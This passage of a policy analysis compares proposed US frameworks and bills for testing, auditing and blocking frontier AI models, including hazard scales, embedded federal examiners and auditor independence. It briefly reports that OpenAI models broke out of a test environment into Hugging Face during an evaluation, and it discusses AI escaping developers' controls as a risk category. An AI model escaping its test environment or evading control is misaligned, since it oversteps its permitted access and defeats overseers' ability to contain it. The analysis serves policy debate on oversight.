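The remedy would be a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would write the scale together, test it against real incidents, and publish it within six months with a plan for putting it into effect.

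A team of federal examiners would then work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether the safeguards match the risk. This arrangement is based on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. Because one group of agencies would write the scale and a separate team would apply it, this design avoids the double role that the Federation of American Scientists criticised in the NSA's classified tests.

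The proposal names the subjects its levels would cover but does not describe any of the levels. It does not specify whether the biological levels would concern novices or trained scientists, or whether a cyber level would depend on what a model does alone or with an operator. Evaluators could not use the proposal until the agencies had written the scale.

Testing the scale against incidents is sensible, but it would work better for cybersecurity than for biology. Officials could decide which level the OpenAI models involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face should have been assigned, then check whether that level's safeguards would have prevented the break-in. For biological weapons, they would have to rely mostly on laboratory trials and experts' forecasts.

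It is also unclear what happens if a company's safeguards fall short of its hazard level. Companies could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems, but these penalties appear in a passage on military AI and may not apply to other models. They also would not cover an honest company whose safeguards fell short, and the proposal gives the examiners no explicit power to stop that company from releasing its model.

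### How far the biosafety comparison holds

The proposal also uses the four biosafety levels of American laboratories as a model. According to *AI Governance & Regulatory Compliance Resource*, a background page on tiered safety rules, Level 1 covers well-understood organisms not known to cause disease in adults with healthy immune systems, and requires only standard laboratory practice. Level 2 covers moderate hazards and adds measures such as restricted access, warning signs and cabinets that keep airborne droplets from escaping.

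A laboratory manager can usually look up an organism, consider the planned procedure and find the right biosafety level. Two managers with the same strain and the same plan should reach the same answer, and it should still hold next year. Nobody can look up a new AI model this way, so evaluators have to test it to find out what it can do. Their results depend on the prompts, the software tools and the number of attempts.

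Suppose an AI model reached level 3 on a hazard scale by completing at least 50% of a set of biology tasks. A model might complete 35% of them by itself, 44% with specialist software, and 56% with that software and five attempts at each task. It would be at level 2 in the first two tests and at level 3 in the last. If someone then published a better way to make the model plan its work, the model could move up a level without any change to its weights.

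The safeguards also differ, because biosafety measures keep an organism inside a room, while developers offer their models to millions of people. If an examiner raises a model's hazard level after the developer has published its weights, the examiner cannot recall the copies.

Research that alters organisms is a closer parallel, because scientists can't look up the properties of something they have just made. Under the July 2026 policy on pathogen research, a scientist whose project may have become unexpectedly dangerous must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An AI scale could include a similar duty to report new evidence and reassess the level.

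Brundage and colleagues recommend a related measure for audits, in which auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and the finding lapses automatically when one of them no longer holds. In the example above, an examiner could certify the model at level 2 "with specialist software and one attempt per task", and the certificate would lapse once users could easily make repeated attempts. This is more cumbersome than a biosafety level, but it suits the way models change.

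A published scale would tie each hazard level to the same safeguards at every company, so a reader could compare two companies' results. Under the EU code and the state laws, by contrast, each company sets its own threshold.

### Six months to write it

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the most important requirements in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relied on things that do not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks and a supply of certified assessors. The institute thought that OpenAI had used single sentences to describe work that would take several years. The same criticism applies to the November proposal, which would also need these methods and assessors.

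The government's recent record on speed is mixed. Its replacement for the DNA screening framework, a much narrower subject, arrived 15 months late. But agencies finished the classified cyber tests about two months after President Trump ordered them. They did not have to publish those tests or defend them to outside specialists, so their speed is weak evidence of how long a good public scale would take.

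Models would also improve while the agencies were writing. At the AI Security Institute's February estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months:

2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4.

Levels defined by what a model can do would survive this growth better than levels defined by a score on a particular test, because the next few models might all exceed that score. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), instead proposes that the government set binding standards for each developer's safety framework. The government would develop these standards with the industry, base them on the industry's best practice, and revise them regularly. The revisions would keep the standards current, but they would also give companies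 repeated chances to weaken them.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills before Congress in early December. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a testing regime for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models against federal safety standards. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, which makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three. They published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and then a discussion draft.
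- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence for each release. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

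The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law, so a tester would again have to predict deaths from a test score.

SAFE has the most demanding checks, but most of them would take effect only after 18 months. If cyber tasks kept doubling in length every 4.7 months, they would be about 14 times as long by then. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year the Secretary could halt a model before the standards for judging it applied. Anthropic faced a similar situation in June, although SAFE would give the Secretary clearer legal authority.

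The *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026) is a proposed bill by Hamza Chaudhry, published on 4 December by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It goes further by requiring independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys an AI system that poses certain dangers, and by banning the most dangerous systems outright. The institute's summary mentions cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and evasion of human control. A ban makes the exact definition matter more, because a developer whose system is near the threshold could lose the whole product over one disputed score.

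Anthropic has circulated a much narrower bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the confidential draft. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same casualty and damage figures, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

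The "imminent" requirement would be very hard to test. An evaluator can show that a model gives real help with a weapon, but no test of the model can show whether somebody is about to use it. On a strict reading, the government could not block even a very dangerous model until it had evidence of a plot. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible. A high threshold would at least have protected companies from a repeat of June's suspension.

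| Proposal | Who writes the criteria | Who tests | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November framework | NIST, the national laboratories, and security and health agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Penalties for concealment, recklessness or misrepresentation |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Not named in the summary | Independent testers | A ban on the most dangerous systems |
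| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government can block the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, as a casualty and damage threshold | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A report within 72 hours, and a block if the risk is imminent |

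Other bills would give the work to different agencies. One by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would assign mandatory testing to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and long experience in national security research, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Sanders' bill would create a cabinet-level agency and pause advanced AI development until rules and a review process were in place, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. A pause would solve the problem of writing standards while models improve, but it would place a very heavy burden on developers and users.

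Whether a federal law should replace state laws is a separate dispute. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute to Senator Maria Cantwell's six principles for AI legislation, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A single definition would make an evaluator's job easier, but California's and New York's definitions are already almost word for word the same. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged senators, in a letter published by ARI (2026), not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, though Anthropic's draft would override some.

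### The power to stop a release

Officials who can block a model could also use that power to punish a company they dislike. Rasser, who wants Congress to create a security review agency for AI, takes this concern seriously. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought to limit how its models were used, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, publicly called its chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser writes that some people would see the June suspension as retaliation, though his argument does not depend on that view.

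Under Rasser's proposal, the agency would have a standard process for evaluating security risks, new legal powers for emergencies, and remedies proportionate to the problem. For a narrow jailbreak, for example, it might set a deadline for a fix, with suspension as the last resort. Rasser would apply the same process to every developer whose model raises comparable questions, and eventually seek mutual recognition with allies. He focuses more on the process than on the content of the tests, so the agency would still need something like the November scale to judge models.

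Rasser argues that industry capture and political control, the usual objections to such an agency, are greater dangers without one. In June, one company's private claims about a competitor's product led to a worldwide shutdown, and nobody knows whether a third party had checked them. He therefore wants the agency to have legal protection against capture and enough money to do its own work.

That answers the argument against having an agency, but an agency could still misuse its powers. A published standard would be one check, because a company could use it to show that officials had treated it differently from a rival with the same results. A right of appeal, which Executive Order 14409 lacks, would be another check.

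The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes an earlier bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers would have evaluated their own models with a "take-home test" that the office designed. This would have cost little, but companies would still have judged their own results.

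### What examiners would need

Brundage and colleagues write that in a serious audit, auditors should be able to examine the model's internal workings, how it was trained, and how the company divides its computing power and makes decisions about safety. They should also be able to interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

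Their paper grades audits by four assurance levels. Level 1 reflects the best current practice and is, in their view, a suitable minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So even federal examiners with full access could not promise today that a company had hidden nothing important.

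Two developers have voluntarily begun to give outside evaluators inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

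These arrangements let evaluators learn much more than they could from a public model. Unlike bank examiners, though, the evaluators have no legal authority to enforce their findings. If METR found that a safeguard was inadequate, it could publish the finding but could not order Anthropic to fix it. The agreed scope of an evaluation can also limit access, so an evaluator could be free to publish and still not see the biology results.

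Staffing would constrain any version of the scheme. The chairs of the EU code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it. An American scheme of that size would need 30 to 90 examiners if each company had six, as METR has at Anthropic, not counting people to review their work. The examiners would have to include virologists and specialists in network attacks as well as AI researchers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without all these skills could subcontract or form consortia, and that a new accreditation programme could certify auditors by specialty.

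Auditors also need to be independent of the company that pays them. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This rules out bonuses for good reports, but an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract might still be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would go further by requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, preventing companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and making people wait before moving between industry and audit jobs.

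The paper also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Companies could contribute their expertise to its standards, but the government would have the final say. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. They also have direct experience of how little access evaluators usually get.

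### Models that only the developer uses

A rule that applies only before a model's public release does not cover what happens inside the company. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can do harm even if no customer ever uses it. The coalition that wrote to the Senate also asked for checks before both internal and external deployment, and the SAFE AI Act and the AI Threat Prevention Act would require such checks.

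Testing every version of a model would be impractical because developers make many experimental ones. If a company tried 200 versions in a year and each needed the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for most evaluations, testing would take 4,000 business days. A workable rule would have to exempt small changes, which would require a definition of "small". Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major changes, which seems more realistic than fully testing every version.

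Checks before internal use would not have been enough in July either, because the models escaped during an evaluation. Examiners would need to inspect the test environment before testing begins, which is another reason to have them inside the company.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's own programme relies on promises. In September 2026 AI chief executives signed an accord on super intelligence with President Trump, who has called the accord "morally binding". The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

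According to Stan, the members also decided to ask the President's science advisers for a report on the dangers of AI. The advisers will examine threats to computer systems and vital infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and ways to keep models under control and hold someone accountable for them. The November hazard scale covers similar subjects, so the report could become its scientific basis. But the members did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to a White House account.

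The task force is also building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, the official who had insulted Anthropic's chief executive, leads that work. The leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Companies would need to know what counts as delayed, because existing deadlines for reporting an incident range from two days under the EU code to 15 days in California.

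Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the task force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These audits could do more for outside testing than the accord has, and much sooner than any bill. However, the auditors will start without a government hazard scale, so they will have to judge each company by its own thresholds or by standards the auditors choose.
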